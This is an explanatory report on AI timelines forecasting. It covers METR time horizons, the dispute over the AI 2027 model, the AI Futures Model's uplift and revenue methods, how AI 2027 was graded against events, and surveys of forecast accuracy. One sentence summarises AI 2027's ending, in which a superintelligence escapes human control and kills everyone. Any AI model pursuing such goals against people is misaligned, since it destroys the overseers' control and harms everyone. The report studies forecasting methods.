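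Cotra suggests that very long horizons may not mean much, because a year-long software project, unlike an hour of debugging, is mostly a collection of shorter jobs that can be split among several people. AI that can reliably do two weeks' work might therefore manage projects of almost any size, if other AI systems can divide up the work. She expects this to work only in part, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) similarly predicts that horizons will stop meaning much beyond about a month at 80% reliability.

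The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on coding tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. The horizon is shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies than on METR's. An organisation's forecast of when AI can do the organisation's work could be wrong by several doublings of the horizon in either direction.

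### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

The shape of the curve caused the most disagreement. The *AI 2027* model gave 40% to 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double, then about 4.1 months, then 3.6. The first n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months in total. This total approaches 45 months as n grows, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon at 45 months.

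titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointed out that this happens whatever the starting horizon. Even if AI could only do tasks that take a person a nanosecond, and a superhuman coder had to do tasks lasting a trillion years, the curve would still put its arrival before the end of 2029. The blogger, a computational physicist, argued that so odd a curve needed strong evidence. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal drew another faster-than-exponential curve that fitted them about equally well. A version of the authors' curve fitted to the same data reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while titotal's alternative reached a few months.

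Other objections concerned the code. Running the model backwards implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The authors' preferred method was supposed to begin by extrapolating scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered by hand instead of the results of that calculation. A graph the team had shared widely did not come from the model either.

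In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500. They blamed the poor fit with the past largely on a bug, which had made the median nine months too early. They applied all the fixes suggested by titotal and another critic, plus some small ones of their own. With Lifland's estimates, these changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the version that used only time horizons. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

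The two authors said corrections like this are normal in a young field, and argued that intuition combined with a flawed model is better than intuition alone. That may be true, but the correction was 27 months, so a nonprofit with a two-year grant could have spent the whole grant period preparing for the wrong date.

They defended their assumption of faster-than-exponential growth and said they should have given it even more weight. METR defines a task's length by how long people take to do it, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point if such an AI is possible. They also argued that very long tasks draw on the same planning skills, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less improvement than going from one minute to two. These are reasonable arguments for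 some acceleration, but they do not show when it starts or how strong it is, and the forecast date depends on both.

In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributed much of the disagreement to the question of how closely a model should match past data, and thought titotal sometimes demanded too much. Both sides agreed that plans should be able to survive extreme uncertainty, and Lifland and Kokotajlo added that they must also work if AI arrives soon.

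### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

In December 2025, the group replaced the *AI 2027* model with the AI Futures Model. It simulates how effective compute grows as companies buy more chips and as researchers, with increasing help from AI, find better algorithms. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To predict when this milestone will be reached, the forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute it requires.

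At first they relied on the time horizon, which carried over the old problems. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa found that one of the model's 33 parameters, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. New measurements can also shift the result. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), partly because the group had switched to a newer version of METR's time horizon data.

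In August 2026 the project added two alternative methods, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift. The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's revenue to its capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, then project when revenue will reach that amount. They expect revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. If the required revenue were 30 times today's, a figure invented for illustration, reaching it would take about 18 months at tenfold annual growth and about 23 months at sixfold.

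Revenue is easy to observe but can be a misleading measure of AI progress. A company can raise revenue without improving its AI by charging more or by shifting computers from research to serving customers. It could also fall behind on revenue while its AI improves quickly, if it keeps its best systems for its own staff.

The forecasters give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They find it easier to estimate the uplift an Automated Coder would provide than its time horizon or revenue. They also expect uplift to follow an exponential curve more closely than the time horizon does, so the exact shape of the curve matters less.

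### The uplift formula

An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extrapolate is the part above 1. If that part doubles every D months, the number of months until the Automated Coder arrives is:

t = D × log₂((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at present, 20x on arrival and a doubling time of five months. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 gives about 21 months, which ends in May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives these results:

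| Estimate changed | Doublings needed | Months to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 |
| Uplift of 32x on arrival | 5.0 | 25 |

The uplift on arrival is the hardest number to justify, but it has the least effect. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, changes the result by less than four months. Present uplift matters much more, and in principle anyone could measure it today.

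The evidence on how much AI currently speeds up coding is poor. A METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo used his judgement to combine these figures into an estimate of 2x.

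The doubling time depends even more on surveys. Anthropic's staff reported 1.25x in one survey and 4x seven months later, so the part above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower.

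People probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would have a limited effect on the forecast. If staff always reported twice the true gain, the doubling time would be unaffected. If Kokotajlo's estimate of present uplift contained the same error, the true figure would be 1.5x, and the milestone would arrive one doubling, or five months, later. It would be worse if the exaggeration had grown as staff became more enthusiastic. Some of the apparent growth may also come from a change of method between the two surveys, since the earlier figure was a median among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean.

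In the full model, forecasters enter the present uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates how the difficulty of coding tasks must vary to produce them. It then calculates the effective compute at which AI can do the whole range of tasks, so forecasters don't need to set a fixed uplift for arrival. In the model, progress also accelerates as AI takes over more of the work, so uplift eventually grows faster than the simple formula assumes.

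Faster coding produces a smaller speed-up in overall AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, another 2026 assessment, puts the engineering speed-up at a leading company at 1.6x, but the speed-up in overall progress at only 1.15x to 1.2x. It explains that engineering is only part of research labour, that experiments also need computing power, and that better algorithms are only one source of progress. A planner who reads "2x uplift" as "AI is advancing twice as fast" will expect milestones too early.

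### Simulation and judgement

Each of these estimates is uncertain, so forecasters give the computer a range for each. The computer draws a value from every range, calculates a date for the milestone, and repeats the process. The forecast probability that the milestone arrives by a given year is the share of runs in which it does.

Kwa built a model with only eight parameters, partly to make this easier to follow. It has two equations:

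S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is human research labour and C is computing power. The fraction of research tasks that AI has automated, f, follows an S-shaped curve, σ, which reaches one half when effective compute (C × S) reaches E, and v sets how quickly the curve rises. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so their effective labour is doubled when half of the tasks are automated and multiplied by a hundred when 99% are. Better software automates more tasks, which speeds up the improvement of software.

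The exponents limit this feedback. If α is 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in effective labour makes software improve only about 2.5 times as fast. A larger β makes each further improvement harder to find. In the median run, AI automates 99% of AI research and development in 2032. Varying the parameters one at a time showed that β and v affect the date most.

Kwa made cautious assumptions and left out time horizons, so the result is some evidence that early dates do not depend on the disputed curve. The evidence is limited because he spent only about 15 hours on the project and took his parameters from other timelines models and asking around. He also doubted that anyone could test the model against past data, since AI had automated very little research before 2025.

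A simulation captures only the uncertainty its builders put in. The original *AI 2027* model treated the 10% reduction in doubling time as exact, much as Cotra had treated the rate of algorithmic progress. Both numbers turned out to be among the most important in their models.

Forecasters adjust their models' results by hand. The *AI 2027* model gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. He now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth. In August 2026 he again set his dates later than the model's. The adjustment was smaller this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model allowed for.

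His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he reduced its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Kokotajlo instead became slightly more confident, because the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods had produced such similar results. He also moved his dates one month earlier after comparing *AI 2027* with actual events.

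This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the parameters for all three methods, which also share a simulation of how effective compute grows. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted that they might have favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift formula before he set his uplift parameters. The agreement also gave little protection against surprise, since the group still revised its forecasts sharply in November.

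### As fast as is technically feasible

None of these methods predicts whether governments or companies will slow AI down. Cotra's model left out such slowdowns, and Kwa's conclusions assume no deliberate slowdown. Since August 2026, all of the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also been conditional on no deliberate slowdown.

Its members considered this more informative than estimating the chance of every possible slowdown. Data on chips, algorithms and uplift can help forecasters estimate how soon developers could build an Automated Coder, but are little help in predicting whether two governments will sign a treaty. Keeping the questions separate also gives people who want a slowdown a baseline for estimating how much time it would add.

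These forecasts leave out the chance that political decisions slow AI down, so their users have to account for it themselves. Suppose Tidewater's staff accept Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 if nobody slows AI down. If they also think there is a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent one by then, their overall forecast should be 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%.

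## Checking a published scenario against events

Forecasters who write a dated scenario of AI development with specific figures can start checking it within months, whereas a model's forecast that the Automated Coder will arrive in 2028, for example, can't be checked until then. In the four-step method the AI Futures Project describes, forecasters write a detailed, concrete scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and estimate how fast if they are, and then move the forecast earlier or later to match.

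Daniel Kokotajlo published his first year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The scenario ran through 2026. In it, he predicted American restrictions on exporting AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He also expected AI propaganda to be very effective. According to the blog Second Thoughts, one of the people who later wrote *AI 2027* has acknowledged that such propaganda has been less effective than feared.

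The second attempt, *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, was much more ambitious. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The story has one ending in which people slow the race down and keep control, and another in which they do not and a superintelligence kills everyone. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. Its stated goal was to predict accurately, and it offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

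Nobody on the AI 2027 team expected every detail to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the team chose what it thought most likely for the big questions, such as timing and how far governments get involved, but then had to fill in specifics it knew were improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems end up with in the story. The team therefore measures speed rather than counting how many details came true, which would be a poor test.

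### The February 2026 grading

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1x means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario. Overall, the team put the pace at about 0.65x. It judged most predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
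| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The clearest miss was the benchmark score, which rose by 2.5 points rather than the scenario's 13. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about six months after publication rather than two. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule. The possible exception was the largest training run, because the team thought no company had done one substantially bigger than the run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

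The result for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which prediction is used. The horizon grew 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the widely shared graph, which did not match the team's own model, and 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The second comparison is the better test of the model. But the public saw the graph, and anyone who planned around it expected much faster progress than METR later measured.

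AI's speed-up of software research was far behind the forecast in *AI 2027*, largely because the scenario's starting estimate was too high. After the scenario was published, METR reported a trial in which experienced developers took longer when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up, and estimated that AI had only reached the scenario's original starting level by late 2025. It told readers that this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh, because there had been real progress during the year.

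Second Thoughts drew a less flattering conclusion. By the team's own estimate, the speed-up in AI research was only 17% of what it had predicted for that point. The overall 65% came mainly from indicators such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in practice. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which had since overtaken the prediction, is such a measure. The reply is fair, but the second half of *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, so a large error there matters more than a good revenue forecast.

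The choice of average also affects the result. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. The team instead averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%. It preferred this method because most of its uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and the other categories provide more evidence about that.

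### Turning a pace into a date

The time an event would take at a given pace is its time from publication in the scenario divided by that pace. *AI 2027* places coding automation around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, it would take 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months, which is December 2027. Superintelligence, 33 months after publication in the scenario, would take about 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. The gap between the two events would grow from one year to about a year and a half.

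The averages from February give quite different dates for the same event:

| Average used | Pace | Months after publication | Coding automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across categories, lowest | 0.58 | 36 | April 2028 |
| Headline figure | 0.65 | 32 | December 2027 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 0.75 | 28 | August 2027 |
| Median of individual predictions | 0.84 | 25 | May 2027 |

The starting date matters too. Counting to March 2027 instead of January gives 23 / 0.65, or about 35 months, which is March 2028.

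Measurements of pace made soon after publication are especially sensitive to small differences in dating. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from that autumn, found that everything the scenario had scheduled for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and put the delay at about a month. If the scenario allowed four months for these events and they took five, progress is running at 0.8 times the scenario's pace, and coding automation slips from January to June 2027. If they took five and a half months, it slips to about September. A two-week disagreement about when some fairly vague predictions came true therefore moves the forecast by about three months.

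The calculation also assumes a constant pace. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. When it used its model to allow for this, the period from coding automation to superintelligence moved from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. It is just as possible that the pace will increase. If AI begins to speed up AI research, as it does in the scenario, a pace measured beforehand will be too low.

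### The August regrading

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo calculated that a 60% pace would put it in early 2028.

Some of the rise may reflect changes in what the team graded rather than faster progress. The team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had been badly wrong. It also dropped the computing predictions for late 2025, left out the Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and began to estimate the research speed-up separately for public AI systems and those that companies use internally. There are good reasons to retire old predictions, but these changes mean the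 February and August figures are not directly comparable.

The team considered the scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. The account of mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and makes acquiring computing power a high priority. The team is not expert on China but thought it would probably have heard if this had happened. Some related details were more accurate. The scenario had Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and an analysis using a combined benchmark score put the gap at about seven months.

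The scenario also has OpenBrain secure against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees by this point. The team thought Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that standard, partly because they were not secure against current AI agents. The scenario was most wrong about how much the public cares about AI. The survey the team had chosen as its measure showed no increase.

A pace multiplier can't properly account for a miss like the one about China. If the Chinese government never consolidates its AI projects, the prediction is wrong rather than slow, and later parts of the scenario that depend on it may be wrong too. In the method's third step, the graders have to judge whether events are going in a different direction altogether.

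### The graders and the evidence

The forecasters choose what to predict, which measures to use, when to retire a prediction and how to average the results. The AI Futures Project has been open about most of these choices and published its estimates in a spreadsheet. When a survey showed less public interest in AI than the team had predicted, the team wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, because its impression was that people cared much more about AI than a year before. A commenter objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who are interested in it, and one of the authors agreed that outsiders should trust the chosen survey over the authors' impression. The team still counted the survey, which lowered its estimate of the pace of events relative to the scenario, although it could easily have argued for leaving it out because public interest is weak evidence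 of how fast AI is improving.

The indicators are also not fully independent, because revenue, valuations, data centre spending and electricity use all depend on the same investment boom. A forecaster who predicted that boom would have scored well on all four without any insight into what AI would be able to do.

Some predictions were easy, such as OpenBrain training its AI to follow a written document of rules and principles. The team acknowledged that companies were already doing this when *AI 2027* came out. A fairer test would compare the scenario with what other forecasters expected at the time. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked back over 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred, while AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. As of the August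 grading, *AI 2027* had also predicted faster progress than occurred, which few other forecasts did.

Outside checks help, though they may not be fully independent. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes a website with a page for each prediction, listing the evidence for and against it and what would change its status. AI agents gather the evidence every week, and a person approves each change. That person has no connection to the scenario's authors but uses their grading as one of several reference points, so agreement between the tracker and the authors' grading is weaker evidence than it seems.

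### How the authors' medians moved

The authors have published enough dated statements to show how their forecasts changed. The table gives their median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as listed in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The authors shortened these medians by a year and a half in April 2026, so the row for that month is calculated by subtracting that amount.

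| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, a few months before *AI 2027* came out. He moved it to 2028 mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him that there would be a considerable gap between AI passing research benchmarks and AI doing the actual work. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the scenario's timelines forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as its other contributors expected.

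Kokotajlo and Lifland both lengthened their timelines during 2025. In July, Lifland revised his to account for corrections to the team's model and METR's trial with experienced developers. In August, Kokotajlo largely agreed with an argument by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt had thought it reasonable to expect very fast progress in 2025, which might have raised METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August, but he argued that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. In November, Kokotajlo said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and Lifland added two more years to his timeline after seeing early results from the AI Futures Model.

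Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction in April 2026 and shortened their timelines. After seeing newer METR data, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, both forecasters also gave some weight to the rapid growth of coding agents such as Anthropic's, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after release. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

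The scenario grading had little direct influence on these forecasts. In April it was one of several supporting arguments. In August, Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder one month earlier because of it. This small influence seems about right, because the grading's result depends so much on the choice of average, but it means the team's published dates came mostly from models and judgement.

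### Reading 2027 as a promise

The authors knew before publication that the year in the title no longer matched their medians, although readers could easily take it as a firm prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had later medians, and Alexander suggested treating the story as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

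When the team published new forecasts at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that a leading expert had delayed the end of the world. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected to three errors in the coverage. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the team was confident about 2027. Several outlets had compared the old mode (the most likely year) with a new median, which exaggerated the change. Some had also taken the default date on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the site explained that its defaults were Lifland's estimates.

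The team changed the website to show Kokotajlo's estimates first. It had already added a note to the front of *AI 2027* in November 2025, saying that 2027 was the most likely year and that the authors' medians were somewhat later. The errors continued anyway. In October, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. According to the team's record, his median was 2028 when the scenario came out and December 2030 that January. He had shortened his timelines since then, so the headline also got the direction of his latest change wrong.

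### Five months ahead

Within a month of that article, the team thought that actual progress had moved ahead of the scenario on the measure where it had been furthest behind. METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Nineteen months after publication, this measure had therefore reached the scenario's 24th month, a pace of 24 / 19, or about 1.26 times the scenario's.

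The new forecast was that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This was a large change even for Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group and had previously given a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. The group tried several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its existing model that matched the new estimate, the median was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match its estimate for May 2026 gave a later date.

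The evidence for such a large change is thin. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were revising their forecasts too quickly. Anthropic had probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, and that, rather than AI, would account for some of the acceleration.

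Tadepalli also doubted the estimates from Anthropic's staff, who had used emoji reactions in informal polls to report how much faster AI made them. Their estimates had reached 12x by October. He calculated that even a 7x speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its latest AI rather than an older model, the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3x. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI asked about giving up newer AI for older AI, but the difference is still large enough to matter.

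He also pointed out that METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research, so it gives people who think superintelligence will need slow data collection in other fields no reason to change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepted the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. He thought much of the sudden movement came from people who should have revised their views months earlier, and advised against any plan that depended on the crucial events happening, or not happening, in 2027.

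MIT Technology Review did its own check in December and found the scenario largely correct on revenue, electricity use, data centre spending, and AI's coding and hacking abilities, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026). Kokotajlo told the magazine that core capabilities were ahead of schedule. Until a few weeks earlier, Johannes Haus, a consultant who tracks 66 hypotheses drawn from the scenario, had put progress at about 70% of what was projected.

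The scenario's predictions about society were much less accurate. The stock market had not risen 30%, and there had been no protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington, although measures against data centres did well in the midterm elections. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, noted that the promised productivity gains had not appeared. The scenario is therefore more useful to a safety team deciding when its tests must be ready, which depends on capabilities, than to a campaign that needs voters or ministers to be alarmed by a certain date.

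Further checks may be harder because most of the scenario's decisive events happen inside the company, where the public cannot see them. METR's November estimate already relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic supplied, much of it redacted in the published report. According to Newsroom America, the magazine warned that companies may stop releasing their best models if those become more valuable as internal tools than as products, and outsiders might then be unable to check *AI 2027* again.

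## How accurate the forecasts have been

The AI Futures Project graded a scenario that its own members had written. Judging forecasts more broadly requires many forecasters answering the same questions, a settled answer to each question, and a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change. One-year forecasts come closest to meeting these conditions. For forecasts of several years, only a few dozen questions have settled answers. Most forecasts made decades ahead were too vague to score or are about dates that have not yet arrived.

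### One year ahead

AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. According to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people took part, and they could skip any question. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, found that most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some experience of AI through work or study, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The respondents were therefore much more like the staff of AI safety organisations than the general public.

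| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, problems from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
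| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast for the benchmarks was far more accurate than assuming no change. For public concern, the median forecast missed by 1.4 percentage points, while assuming no change would have missed by about 0.2.

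The two closest forecasts were partly lucky. OpenAI announced a new model, o3, partway through the survey, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards, so the errors nearly cancelled out. The 25% was OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI, whose tests were used to resolve the forecasting question, put o3 closer to 19%. The final RE-Bench score comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks rival models might have scored higher if they had been tested. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents were partly forecasting scores on a version of the test that did not exist yet.

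The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some of the few dozen people who explained their forecasts had reasoned from how hard the problems looked instead of extending the trend. Many also wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

Revenue surprised the forecasters most. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents would have been too low even with the correct figure, because they expected revenue to double or triple and it grew about 4.8-fold. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, scored her own answers in Planned Obsolescence and found them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

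Respondents could also give 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, the share of intervals that contained the true value ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified and averaged 81%, which is very good calibration. On revenue, the share was only 58%. These figures come from about 900 intervals, but everyone was predicting the same seven quantities, and one surprise can make most of the forecasts wrong at once. The sample is therefore closer to seven independent observations than to 900.

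The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the autonomy level would do the same, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three levels rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A fourth forecast, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

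Three answers are too few to judge anyone's skill. In the biological question, a model reached OpenAI's high level if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give anyone with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat, so the date depended on whichever condition was easier to meet. Many forecasters argued that truly new threats were beyond AI, and Epoch AI thinks they were correct. Their error was paying too little attention to the second condition, which GPT-5.2 appears to have met.

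### What benchmark forecasts leave open

Respondents with short timelines did no better in the survey than those with long ones, though they might be expected to if they understood AI progress better. Epoch AI split the respondents by whether they expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030. On the benchmark questions, the short-timeline group averaged −0.014 and the other group 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

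The groups disagreed somewhat about the benchmarks, with the short-timelines group tending to forecast higher scores. But much of the disagreement about timelines is about what a high score means, so two people can forecast the same score for December and differ by 20 years on when such AI will arrive. For example, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil differ on how closely benchmarks track progress towards it. Lifland's median was around 2031 at the time, while Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that such AI is decades away.

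Bayes' rule shows how little an accurate score forecast can then settle:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if timelines are short) / P(result if timelines are long)

Suppose Tidewater's staff think short and long timelines are equally likely. Suppose also that people with short timelines gave a 30% chance to a result in the range that occurred, and people with long timelines gave it 28%. The odds of short timelines rise from 1 to 30/28, so the staff should give them a 52% chance. Even a very accurate forecast barely changes these probabilities if the rival view predicted nearly the same result.

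A forecaster could have predicted RE-Bench scores perfectly and still been badly wrong about how much AI was helping programmers. The benchmark's tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, and few of them involve several jobs at once. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and results that may take weeks to interpret. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) found in May that o4-mini had already passed the median human expert on five of the tasks when both had 32 hours in total. Yet in METR's trial that year, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools.

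Social effects also depend on human behaviour that benchmarks do not measure. Revenue depends on prices and how quickly businesses buy, and public concern depends on what else voters are worried about. Epoch AI suggests that the survey did worse on these forecasts partly because there is less past data to extrapolate. Respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern in the same year, so an organisation cannot correct such forecasts by making them all more or less aggressive.

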